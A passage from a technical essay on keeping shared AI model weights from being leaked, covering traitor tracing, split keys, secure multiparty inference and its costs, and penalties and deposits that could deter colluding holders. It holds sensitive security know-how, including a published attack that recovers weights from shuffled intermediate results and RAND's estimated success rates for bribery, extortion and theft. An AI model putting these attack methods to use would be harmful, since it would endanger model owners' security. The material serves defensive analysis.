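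Weights also make it easier for a box to detect a test, because they follow a pattern. A made-up share produces a block that looks random, so the sellers can program the box to return nothing unless the block looks like weights. Suppose that all eight numbers in a genuine block lie between one millionth and one, ignoring the sign, and that the box checks for this. In a common two-byte format, a block of random bits would pass about once in 700 million cases. An investigator who had the box as a file might still be able to make enough attempts to get a block through, unless the sellers applied the check to several blocks at once.

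(Some proposals divide the parameters without secret sharing. In the setting that Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider, participants train and run a model together while each processes only a part of it, and the aim is that nobody ever has the full set of weights. If only one participant handled each part, a leaked part would point to that participant without any tracing scheme. Whoever distributed the parts would also be a suspect.)

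### A short key for a long file

In the second design, the owner encrypts the 2 TB file with a random key and splits only the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a similar approach, a file format for encrypted weights that is meant to withstand an attacker who has the complete file but not the keys. A separate service, the key broker, keeps the keys. The design assumes that the broker is trustworthy and does not cover how to protect it. Five organisations that did not trust a single broker could replace it by splitting the keys among themselves.

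Storage is then no longer a reason to prefer one scheme over another, since even in the decoder scheme a holder's key takes up only 1.1 megabytes. The holders don't all have to store the whole encrypted file. The owner can use an *erasure code*, a method that data centres use to survive disk failures, to split the file into five pieces of about 0.67 TB each, any three of which restore it.

A key also fits the definitions better than weights do, because it is random, as the 2024 model assumes, and a part of it is worth little. Someone who buys a quarter of a 128-bit key can't read any of the weights without finding the other 96 bits, which no existing computer can do, whereas a quarter of the parameters would give them a quarter of the model.

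The disadvantage is that a quorum can now leak the model by publishing a 128-bit key, which is 32 characters in hexadecimal. A security team that monitors network traffic might notice someone sending out 2 TB, which takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but it would not notice a key on a slip of paper. The owner should therefore restrict access to the encrypted file as well, even though it is unreadable without the key.

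### What happens after decryption

With a split key, a trace can identify holders who sold a box or a decoder, but it provides no evidence about the weights once they are decrypted. The decrypted weights are an ordinary 2 TB file on the machine that decrypted them, and anyone with access to that machine can copy the file without a key, a box or a decoder.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. It recommends giving people access only if they need it and only for as long as they do, and watching for unusual behaviour. Even if five organisations guard their key shares perfectly, an engineer at the data centre that runs the model could still leak it. Sharing the parameters has the same weakness if a quorum has to rebuild the file before using it.

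Traitor tracing suits broadcasters better because they send something new every day. Customers need a working decoder to watch each new programme, so pirates have to keep supplying decoders, and an investigator can buy one. Test ciphertexts look like ordinary broadcasts. After a successful trace, the broadcaster can revoke the pirate's keys.

A file of weights that never changes offers none of these advantages. A quorum can recover the file's key once and sell that instead of a decoder, and the key, like the rebuilt weights, can't be traced to anyone. If a customer insists on a decoder, the sellers can make one that decrypts only this file's ciphertext and returns nothing for any other input. It needs no memory, because the sellers know the ciphertext in advance. The guarantees for decoders cover those that work on newly created ciphertexts, so they don't apply to this one. Changing the holders'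 keys afterwards doesn't help either, because the customer already has the weights.

Tracing becomes more useful if the holders protect a series of models with the same split key. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every three months. A decoder sold in January is worth more if it can also open the April version, but then it has to accept a ciphertext its builders have never seen, so an investigator could disguise a test as that version. The sellers could avoid this risk by selling the key to each version separately, but they would then have to cooperate and find buyers four times a year, risking exposure each time.

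Marks in the weights are useful because they remain in the file after decryption. They also work well with key sharing. For the ten marked versions described earlier, the owner could store ten encrypted files in one place, 20 TB in total, and give each holder six short key shares instead of 12 TB of parameter shares.

Special hardware could prevent copying instead of helping to identify the culprit afterwards. The holders could agree to release the key only to a tamper-proof module that decrypts the weights internally and never outputs them. Gekker and colleagues place such a module eighth on their list of priorities. It would stop the engineer at the data centre from copying the weights, but not a quorum of holders who pooled their key shares and decrypted the file on another computer.

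The owner could stop the quorum as well by deriving the file's key from two secrets, one split among the holders and one that never leaves the module. Colluders would then have to break into the module, however many shares they had. But the holders would depend on whoever built the module, and they would lose the model if every module with the second secret failed.

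## Running a model on shares while keeping them traceable

Holders can run a model with secure multiparty computation (MPC) without ever decrypting it, so an engineer at the data centre has no file of weights to copy. But the holders use their shares for every word the model produces, and colluders can pool or sell these shares like any others. Tracing would have to cover every share that appears during the computation, and apparently only one published construction attempts this.

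### Addition and multiplication on shares

Ordinary MPC needs *linear* shares, meaning that adding two shares gives a share of the sum, and multiplying a share by a public number gives a share of the product. Shamir shares are linear, so the holders in an earlier example could add the weights 7 and 4 without exchanging messages.

A language model mostly multiplies weights by numbers computed from the prompt and adds up the results. Suppose the 7 is a weight and the 4 is such a number. The holders' shares are 10, 13 and 16 for the 7, and 5, 6 and 7 for the 4. Each holder multiplies its two shares, which gives 50, 78 and 112. These values lie on the parabola 28 + 19x + 3x², whose value at 0 is the product, 28. Because the curve is a parabola and not a line, it takes three holders instead of two to find the 28, and further multiplications would require even more holders.

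The holders therefore return to a line after every multiplication. Here they use the fact that 28 = 3 × 50 − 3 × 78 + 112. Each holder splits its own product with a new random line and sends a piece to each of the others. Each then multiplies its three pieces by 3, −3 and 1 respectively and adds the results, which gives it a share of 28 that lies on a line. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published a protocol based on this principle in 1988. It needs at least 2t − 1 holders for a threshold of t, so with five holders the threshold can be at most three.

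For higher thresholds, the holders can use *Beaver triples*. A triple consists of two random numbers and their product, say 2, 9 and 18, which the holders have as shares and nobody knows. The holders reveal only the differences 7 − 2 = 5 and 4 − 9 = −5, which look random because nobody uses the triple again. The product is then

18 + 5 × 9 + (−5) × 2 + 5 × (−5) = 28.

The 18, 9 and 2 stay shared throughout, and the holders only add them or multiply them by public numbers. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses this method with *additive shares*, the simplest linear kind. These shares add up to the secret and are useless unless all are present.

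If the weights were public, each holder could multiply its shares of the input by them without contacting the others. When the weights are secret, the holders must do every such multiplication together. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports how much data this takes for a small model that predicts how a drug interacts with a protein. Each server sends 41.5 megabytes per prediction when the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret, compared with half a megabyte when only the drug is. Part of that reduction comes from redesigning the model.

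The holders can exchange the messages for multiplying by a whole matrix of weights at once. The steps between these multiplications are slower because they involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which these steps take 75 to 90 per cent of the total time. A single such step usually requires dozens of rounds of messages.

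### Why intermediate results must stay secret

The holders could save most of this time by revealing the numbers that pass between layers and computing the difficult steps directly on them. According to Li and colleagues, such designs run tens of times faster, but the revealed numbers can expose the weights.

Suppose part of a layer has the weights 7 and 4. For one prompt, its inputs are 1 and 2 and its output is 15. For another, its inputs are 3 and 1 and its output is 25. Anyone who sees these inputs and outputs has two equations with two unknowns and can solve for the weights. A real layer has thousands of inputs, so an attacker needs thousands of equations, but solving them is routine.

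Some designs shuffle the numbers before revealing them. Even 100 numbers have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, far too many to guess. Li and colleagues broke this defence by sending almost the same numbers through a layer several times. Each number in one shuffled list then has a close neighbour in the next, so an attacker can match the two lists. Small random rounding errors in the MPC protocol provided the slight differences the attack needs. The recovered weights have their rows and columns in a different order but compute the same results. For GPT-2 and a model with 70 million parameters, the necessary queries cost about one dollar.

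A single holder who saw the intermediate results of a shared model could do the same without accomplices. Those results must therefore stay split into shares, but colluders can then sell these shares instead of their shares of the weights. A buyer who collects enough of them over several thousand *tokens* (words or pieces of words) can rebuild a layer's inputs and outputs and solve the equations. Goyal and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in extending their scheme from storage to computation, because traceable shares of the starting values don't help if the shares of later values are ordinary.

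### How fast MPC inference is

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran a seven-billion-parameter model on three servers, and generating one token took about five minutes. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, describes this as the first such test at that size.

*MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the same protocols on a local network and measured 75.5 seconds for a model of the same size, apparently per token. It reduced this to between 36 and 58 seconds by having the model ignore most of the earlier text. Choosing what to ignore also takes a lot of time and communication, because the choice has to stay secret too. In one example, picking a quarter of 1,024 earlier tokens one by one took 4.8 seconds and 416 megabytes of messages. Sorting the tokens into 64 groups and picking whole groups took 0.065 seconds and 1.1 megabytes. The model kept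 most of its accuracy on most tests, but at the fastest setting its score on a retrieval task fell from 32.5 to 19.8 per cent.

Better hardware and protocols have made smaller models much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports tests on two servers with BERT-large, an older model of about 340 million parameters that analyses text instead of writing it. Processing a text of 128 tokens took 3.0 seconds and required 2.4 gigabytes of messages, or about 19 megabytes per token. Each run also needed 37 gigabytes of new keys, or another 290 megabytes per token.

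| Test | Model size | Servers | Time | Servers that may collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 3 | about 5 minutes per token | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 3 | 36 to 58 seconds, apparently per token | None |
| *FuseFSS* | 340 million parameters | 2 | 3.0 seconds for 128 tokens | None |

At 36 seconds per token, a 300-word answer (about 400 tokens) takes four hours. The largest current models have far more than seven billion parameters, and *From Models to Services* notes that most tests use models no larger than about the size of BERT. As a rough extrapolation, a model with four times as many layers, each four times as wide, would have 64 times as many weights (about 450 billion) and 16 times as many intermediate results. Each token would take about 10 minutes if the time grew in proportion to the intermediate results, or about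 40 minutes if it grew in proportion to the weights.

Distance between the servers adds to this. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each takes 100 rounds of messages. In a data centre where a round takes 0.2 milliseconds, the servers wait 1.6 seconds per token for messages to arrive. If the servers are on different continents and a round takes perhaps 100 milliseconds, they wait more than 13 minutes per token.

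The last column of the table matters more for tracing. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) reports that studies in this field usually assume all parties follow the protocol and, if there are more than two, that most of them are honest. With three servers, any two can rebuild the weights by pooling their shares while still following the protocol, so the protocol can't detect it. Larger groups allow a higher threshold, which makes collusion harder to organise but adds no evidence against those who collude. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with 11 to 63 parties and a method that hides several numbers in one polynomial.

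Organisations willing to trust a device can run inference much faster. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with MOSAIC, in which a trusted processor hands most of the work to three untrusted ones without revealing the model to them. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the trusted side spends 43 milliseconds on each token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports 1.9 seconds for a complete inference with an eight-billion-parameter model. In that design, the parties check which model is running instead of splitting it. Neither design gives the holders shares to compute on, so the model's security depends on the trusted environment instead of a threshold.

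### A truth table for every gate

The 2021 scheme of Goyal and colleagues does not fit ordinary MPC because its shares are not linear. Each bit of a holder's ordinary share is the inner product of a private string and a mask. In the earlier example, the string 0110 and the mask 1011 gave the bit 1. If a second secret has the string 0011 and the mask 0101, its bit is also 1. The two bits add up to 0, since only whether the sum is odd or even matters. But if holders add their traceable shares, the strings give 0101 and the masks give 1110, whose inner product is 1, so the result is wrong.

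The holders could run a small MPC protocol at each step to rebuild the two input values, compute the result and share it again in traceable form. But the shares inside that protocol would also have to be traceable, which is the original problem.

Goyal and colleagues avoid it with *traceable delegation*, in which a client splits up the computation itself among several servers. For a shared model, the client would be the owner and the servers would be the holders. Any computation on bits can be written as a circuit of *gates*, each of which turns two bits into one. Before the computation starts, the owner prepares the circuit as follows:

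1. For every wire that carries a bit, the owner draws a random masking bit. A masking bit of 1 flips the true value, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.
2. For every gate, the owner writes a truth table with four entries, one for each pair of masked inputs. Each entry is the correct output, masked in the same way.
3. The owner shares every entry among the holders with the traceable scheme.

Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose the masking bits are 1 and 0 for its inputs and 1 for its output. The table then looks like this:

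| Masked inputs | True inputs | True output | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both true inputs are 1, the owner sends the masked inputs 0 and 1. The holders rebuild only the second of the four entries, which is 0, and use it as a masked input for the next gate. After the last gate they return the masked result, and the owner removes the mask.

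The holders can rebuild an entry without showing each other their private strings. They first exchange their shares of the masks, then publish only the inner products. If they showed each other the strings, a dishonest owner could get them from a single accomplice and frame everyone else.

### Tracing through the unread entries

A collector can now ask the holders for functions of everything they saw during the computation. Suppose the collector's program can tell whether the owner's inputs were 1 and 1 or some other pair. To find a seller, the owner makes up new records for the holders and changes the unread entries one at a time to 0, the value the holders read. After three changes, all four entries are 0. The masked inputs also look random, so the records no longer contain any information about the true inputs. The owner then reverses the procedure, ending with records for the other pair.

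The program's answers differ between the two ends of this row, so at least one step must change them. That step switches the secret behind a single entry from one bit to another. The owner can therefore apply the 2021 scheme's trace to that entry and extract a private string from what a holder sold.

The tables are secure for only one computation. Suppose the owner uses the same table again for the inputs 1 and 0. The masked inputs are now 0 and 0, and the holders read a 1. The output changed when only the second input did, which can happen in an AND gate only if the first input is 1, so the holders have learned a secret bit from two uses. Goyal and colleagues do not claim that the tables are reusable. A language model runs its whole circuit for every token, so the owner would need a new set of tables for each token.

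The guarantee also covers only the client's input, because every holder knows the circuit, so the weights would have to be part of the input to be protected. For a model with a trillion parameters, the owner would have to mask 2 terabytes of weights with new random bits for each token and send them to every holder. The owner would also need the complete model. This arrangement may suit a client who rents computing power to process private data, but not organisations that share a model so that none of them has all of it.

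### What one token would cost

There is no published gate count for a large language model in this scheme. Assume that one token takes 10¹⁵ gates, which allows about a thousand for each weight of a model with a trillion parameters. A share of a table entry contains at least one private string and one share of a mask, each 128 bits long. Four entries per gate then come to

10¹⁵ × 4 × 256 bits ≈ 10¹⁸ bits,

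or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bytes for each holder. That is 128 petabytes, 64,000 times the size of the model, for one token. Sending it to a single holder at 100 gigabits per second would take about four months. This is a minimum, since a share in the published scheme takes up 4 kilobytes, which would raise the total to 16 exabytes.

The owner and each holder also have to generate the strings in a two-party computation. At a million strings per second, the 4 × 10¹⁵ strings for one token would take them 127 years.

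The guarantee against sellers weakens as the circuit grows. For stored secrets, the chance of convicting a seller depends on the program's advantage ε, the difference in how often it outputs 0 for two possible secrets. For delegation, Goyal and colleagues use the same formula but replace ε with ε/(8|C|), where |C| is the number of gates. The factor 8|C| comes from the length of the row, because the proof must cover a program whose behaviour changes by the same tiny amount at every step.

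With five holders, a threshold of four and a program that never errs, the guaranteed probability of convicting anyone was 62.5 per cent for a stored secret. With 10¹⁵ gates, the new value of ε is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the guaranteed probability is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even if the holders sold records covering a trillion tokens, and each token gave the owner an independent chance, the guaranteed probability would be about 1 in 6,400.

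No seller would be deterred by such a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that tracing is impossible. The bound covers the worst program a collector could write, and real ones may be easier to trace. If a program's answers depended on a single entry, for example, the whole difference would occur at one step, and the formula for that step would again give 62.5 per cent. The owner could find the step by testing the middle of the row, then the middle of the half where the answers change, and so on, about 53 times. (Each test would require new records of at least 128 petabytes per holder.)

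A better proof may also be possible. In the full version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues show that the tracing probability for a stored secret doesn't fall as the secret gets longer. A longer secret adds more private strings to each share, and any one of them is enough to convict a holder. The truth tables also contain an enormous number of such strings, but the proof for delegation uses only one entry at a time. A proof that used them all might remove the division by |C|, though it would not make the tables any smaller.

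### Hidden points in a linear computation

The Shamir-based scheme from 2024 looks more suitable, because its shares are still points on a polynomial. Each holder's point x is hidden from the others. A holder can add its shares as usual if it has the same point for every weight, but it can't combine shares from different blocks if the owner draws a new point for each block. MPC would therefore require the shortcut of using one point for the whole file, and that shortcut still lacks a security proof.

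Multiplication is harder. The proportions 3, −3 and 1 in the earlier example are Lagrange factors, which the holders could calculate because everybody knew that their points were 1, 2 and 3. No holder can calculate its factor alone if the points are hidden. But if the holders reveal them, a quorum can again compute everyone else's shares, and an investigator who finds a point in a box can no longer prove who put it there.

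The holders could instead run a small MPC protocol once, from which each learns only its own factor. For the earlier polynomial 7 + 3x + x², with the shares (1, 11), (3, 25) and (5, 47), the factors are 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. Each holder multiplies its share's value by its factor, which gives 165/8, −250/8 and 141/8. These are additive shares, since they add up to the secret, 56/8 = 7, and the holders can use them for the rest of the computation.

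But the new shares no longer contain the points 3 and 5. If the second and third holders build a box from their new shares, the box only has to add the buyer's number to −109/8. An investigator who queries it can learn only −109/8, however many queries they make, so they have no point to look up in the tracing key. The original shares remain traceable, but the colluders have no reason to sell them.

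To keep the hidden points in every new share, a holder who splits a number would have to give each of the others the value of a polynomial at a point that the splitting holder must not learn. Cryptographers have protocols for this, but the holders would have to run one each time they shared an intermediate result. Apparently nobody has published a complete scheme of this kind or measured its overhead.

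The scheme of Baghery and colleagues avoids this difficulty because MPC can use the ordinary Shamir share and ignore the private number that accompanies it. However, colluders can also use their shares without the private numbers.

### Hash searches and marked versions

Snitching conflicts in principle with using MPC to run a model on shares. Snitching works only if reconstructing the weights inside MPC is too slow, but running the model requires shares that MPC can process quickly. Reconstructing the weights from such shares is much easier than running the model on them. With additive shares from three holders, reconstruction takes two additions per weight.

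The owner could lock the working shares behind a hash search, but the holders would have to unlock them before the first query. After that, colluders could pool the unlocked shares without computing any hashes. Locking the shares again after each session would not help, because a holder can keep an unlocked copy.

The marked versions described earlier fit MPC better, because the marks are in the weights and do not depend on the form of the shares. Each of the ten quorums would run its own version, and if a quorum rebuilt the weights from its working shares, the marks would still be in the file. Every computation would need all three members of the quorum, so they would have to use Beaver triples. They would also have to agree on who generates the triples, because a party that did so alone would know the masks and could read the weights by adding the masks to the differences that the holders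 reveal.

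## Who would obtain the evidence, and whom it would deter

Whichever scheme the holders use, an investigator must first obtain evidence from the sale. In the formal definitions, the tracer already has a box, a decoder or the sellers' submissions. In practice, someone has to provide them, and most of the people who could were involved in the sale.

### Agents, whistleblowers and colluders

If Trudy is neither Alice's agent nor under arrest, she might still sell her program and the holders' submissions to Alice anonymously, as Goyal and colleagues mention. A collector who only wants money has a reason to do this, because she already has the secret and would be paid twice.

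For decoders, Boneh and colleagues imagine a whistleblower named William who reveals what the buyer purchased. William could work for the buyer or one of the sellers, as long as he can copy the program.

With snitching, one of the colluders goes to the judge. Dziembowski and colleagues compare this to how authorities contain price-fixing by heavily penalizing the firms they catch. Competition authorities also commonly spare the first cartel member to confess, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do.

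| Scheme | What the investigator needs | Who could supply it | If the buyer keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable sharing from 2021 | The collector's program and the sellers' submissions | An undercover collector, the police, or the collector for a price | Probably only an undercover collector |
| Traceable boxes and decoders | The program | A whistleblower or an undercover buyer | The buyer can delete the program after using it once |
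| Snitching | The strings from the hash search | Whoever did the search | Still available if a colluder did the search |
| Marked versions | A copy of the weights, or answers from it | Anyone who finds the copy or can question it | Nothing appears unless the buyer's copy leaks too |
| Accountable signatures | The signature | The operator of the vault | Available only if the sellers signed |

### A buyer who tells nobody

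A state or rival laboratory that wants the model for itself has no reason to publish it or resell the box. A whistleblower in an intelligence service would have to copy the box before a colleague deleted it, and would risk prison. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies protect their research methods by dividing them among separate groups of employees. A careful buyer could divide work on a stolen model in the same way, so that only a few people ever saw the box.

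Information is more likely to leak from a rival laboratory, because its employees change jobs. But a former employee who knows only where the weights came from can't give the investigator a box to query. Their testimony might win a court case, but it could do that even if the shares weren't traceable.

The remaining way to obtain the evidence is for the owner's agents to pose as buyers. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that spies can pretend to work for anyone and to want anything, which makes recruiting people less risky for them. Because buyers can lie in this way, a holder can't be sure who is making an offer. If one offer in twenty came from the owner's agents and holders couldn't tell which, any seller who delivered a traceable program would have a 5 per cent chance of delivering it to the owner.

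Real buyers could try to prove who they were, for instance by arranging something only a government can do. Test purchases are also awkward when the holders are rivals, because an agent who buys enough shares will hold a quorum. A holder caught buying shares for itself could also claim it was testing the others.

### How feasible are bribery and theft?

For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers interviewed 32 experts and estimated how likely various attackers were to succeed with 38 methods. Six of the methods are particularly relevant to holders of shares:

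| Method | Criminal groups and insiders | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Paying the organisation for access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Deceiving employees, for example by email | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
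| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Breaking into protected hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures assume an average technology company with basic security, except that the last row assumes the hardware protection is in place. A well-guarded holder should therefore do better than the table suggests. Success means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. The experts agreed less about bribery and extortion than about digital attacks.

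The row about paying the organisation comes closest to Trudy's offer, since it covers executives who knowingly and often secretly give a buyer access. The experts thought paying the organisation was less likely to work than bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw, except in top-priority state operations. If they are right, a buyer will often try to get a share without asking the holder's management.

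Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about the theft of research methods, not model weights, and the experts consistently named recruiting and manipulating people as the most important threat. One reason is that a person can convey a valuable idea in a short conversation. A share of a key is just as easy to pass on.

### When a penalty is large enough

A holder who cares only about money will refuse to sell if

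probability of proof × penalty > gain.

Suppose a holder would gain $50 million and has a 5 per cent chance of being convicted and made to pay. To deter the holder, the penalty then has to exceed $50 million / 0.05, or $1 billion.

The 5 per cent is the product of three probabilities. Suppose these are a 10 per cent chance that the evidence reaches the investigator, a 62.5 per cent chance that the trace convicts a seller, and an 80 per cent chance that the owner can collect the penalty. (The 62.5 per cent is the 2021 scheme's guarantee for five holders, a threshold of four and a program that never errs.) A trace that never failed would raise the product to 8 per cent and reduce the necessary penalty to $625 million. Doubling the chance that the evidence reaches the investigator, perhaps through an informant, would help more, reducing the penalty to $500 million.

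The 2021 guarantee also covers convicting only one seller, although at least four must take part. If each is equally likely to be the one convicted, each has only a 1.25 per cent chance of paying the penalty, which must then exceed $4 billion to deter them. A scheme that identifies every contributor avoids this problem.

How much a buyer might offer is hard to know, but RAND's classification of attackers gives an upper limit. It assigns each type of operation a maximum budget, which also has to pay for staff and equipment. If the buyer spent the whole budget on three sellers, and each seller had a 5 per cent chance of paying a penalty, the figures would be:

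| Type of operation | Maximum budget | Payment per seller | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | $1 million | $333,000 | $6.7 million |
| Standard state operation | $10 million | $3.3 million | $67 million |
| Top-priority state operation | $1 billion | $333 million | $6.7 billion |

A large company could credibly promise to pay $67 million. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so deterring standard operations alone would be useful. Few companies could promise $6.7 billion, and a state might offer something other than money, such as access to its market.

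The condition also leaves out holders who want the model for themselves. A government that colludes to run the model without the other holders' consent may value having the model far more than any bribe.

### Deposits, contracts and holders beyond the reach of courts

A deposit is the easiest penalty to collect, because the holder has already paid it. But deposits of $1 billion from each of five holders would tie up $5 billion. If the money could otherwise earn 5 per cent interest, each holder would lose $50 million a year, as much as the seller in the example would gain from its one sale.

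A contract can set the same penalty without tying up any money. However, a company worth $200 million can't lose more than $200 million, whatever the contract says. If it stood to gain $50 million from a leak, the probability of proof would have to exceed 25 per cent to deter it. Courts in common-law countries may also refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

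Small bribes are much easier to deter. Trudy offers Bob $100, and Bob believes a lawsuit would bankrupt him. If his business is worth $1 million, a one in 10,000 chance of losing it is enough to make the sale a bad deal.

The owner may be unable to sue some holders. A government can often claim immunity in foreign courts, and it can protect a domestic company that sold a share on its instructions. RAND counts legal cover among the resources available to major state operations.

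The other holders could still punish such a holder by excluding it from future models. If access to new versions is worth $100 million a year to it, ten years of exclusion would cost it about $1 billion. If anyone can check the proof, the holders don't need a court's verdict, which helps if they are rival states unlikely to accept each other's judges. But the proof only establishes whose share leaked, and the holders would still have to agree to act on it, even against an ally.

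A penalty is unlikely to deter someone who faces a worse threat. RAND's examples of extortion include imprisonment and threats against a person's family. An employee facing either is unlikely to be deterred by the risk that the employer will lose its deposit.

### Stolen or sold?

A trace identifies a share, but it can't show why the share left its holder. The executives may have sold it, an employee may have taken a bribe, or an intruder may have copied it from a server. An employee may also have leaked it unknowingly. RAND describes spies who pay people to try out a supposed new product, and adds that much of the insider risk comes from people who mean no harm.

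Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that organisation A would sell its share and a 10 per cent chance that somebody would steal it. A trace then finds A's share in a box. That result is equally likely whether A sold the share or somebody stole it, so theft is still five times as likely as sale, and the probability that A sold is about 17 per cent. A court that requires proof of intent could not convict A on the trace alone.

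Theft is an even more plausible explanation if the holders have split a key instead of the weights. Computers give off electromagnetic signals and sounds that can reveal what they are processing. According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to steal a complete set of weights this way because the signals carry too little data, but an attacker can use them to steal a key.

Snitching has the same problem. An intruder who steals two holders' strings can do the hash search alone and produce a proof against them. If the judge pays anonymous informants, the intruder can also claim the reward. The reward could attract thieves who have no interest in the model.

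### What liability for negligence would change

The holders could agree that a holder is liable if its share leaks through carelessness. The owner would then have to prove only that A failed to protect its share, not that A's executives sold it. A would also have a reason to watch its staff. Without such a rule, an employee who takes a $1 million bribe risks only their own job and freedom, and their employer can say that it sold nothing.

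The contract would have to define adequate protection. The third of RAND's five security levels, meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, could serve as a starting point. It includes two independent layers of security, an insider-threat programme, and a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive access. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such benchmarks are not a complete standard.

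The penalty for negligence also has to be large enough to deter deliberate sales, because some sellers can make a sale look like a theft. Suppose the penalty is $1 billion for a deliberate sale but only $200 million for negligence. A seller could leave a server unprotected, tell the buyer how to get in, and later admit to poor security. With a 5 per cent chance of proof, its expected penalty would be $10 million, far below its gain of $50 million.

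The holders could close this loophole by making every leak cost the responsible holder the same amount, whatever the cause. But in 2024 RAND considered it impossible for anyone to reach its highest security level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. An honest holder with a 10 per cent chance of having its share stolen and the leak traced to it would face an expected cost of $100 million, and might well refuse to hold a share on those terms. It could buy insurance, but the insurer would also have to work out whether a theft was real.

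### An intrusion as an excuse

A real intrusion can give a dishonest holder an excuse. Suppose attackers broke into holder A's network in March, and A's share turns up in a box in June. A can blame the attackers even if it sold the share in May.

The holders can weaken this excuse by replacing their shares after every reported intrusion, provided that each new share can be distinguished from the old one. If they replaced their shares in April and the box contains A's new share, the March attackers can't have supplied it. A could instead have kept its old share and sold that, but old shares don't combine with new ones, so its accomplices would have to sell their old shares too, and they had no intrusion to blame. The contract should also require holders to report an intrusion within a few days of discovering it, so that they can't wait until a trace has named them.

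Keeping shares in tamper-resistant hardware would make a holder's claim of theft less believable, especially if the holder blamed ordinary criminals. RAND estimates that a criminal group has at most a 20 per cent chance of breaking into such hardware, compared with a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and using an unknown software flaw. A claim that a top-priority state operation stole the share would be harder to dismiss.

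### Hesitant holders and trusted accomplices

The best argument for imperfect tracing is that a buyer needs shares from several holders, so a small drop in each holder's willingness to sell can greatly reduce the buyer's chance of getting enough. Suppose each of five holders independently has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an offer. The chance that at least three accept is then also 50 per cent. If the risk of being traced lowers each holder's chance of accepting to 30 per cent, the chance that at least three accept falls to 16 per cent. If the buyer needs four shares, the chance of getting them falls from 19 to 3 per cent.

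A buyer who has to approach more holders also gives more of them a chance to report the offer. That doesn't require any cryptography, but holders who know that a trace could later expose them have another reason to come forward first.

The calculation assumes that holders decide independently, which is doubtful when some are allies. Suppose A, B and C are allies whose leaders decide for all three. The chance that all three will collude is then the chance that the leaders order it. They don't need a stranger's box because they can rebuild the weights themselves. None of them has much reason to inform on the others, so snitching is unlikely to deter them either.

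Tracing therefore discourages the colluders who are most likely to be caught, and the groups that remain are harder to catch. If distrustful sellers would have supplied most of the informants, the probability of proof falls below 5 per cent as those sellers drop out, and the penalty needed to deter the remaining groups rises.

This is a reason to choose holders who distrust each other, but an owner who picks them from rival countries will find it harder to sue them. Deposits and the threat of exclusion are likely to deter such holders more than contractual damages.
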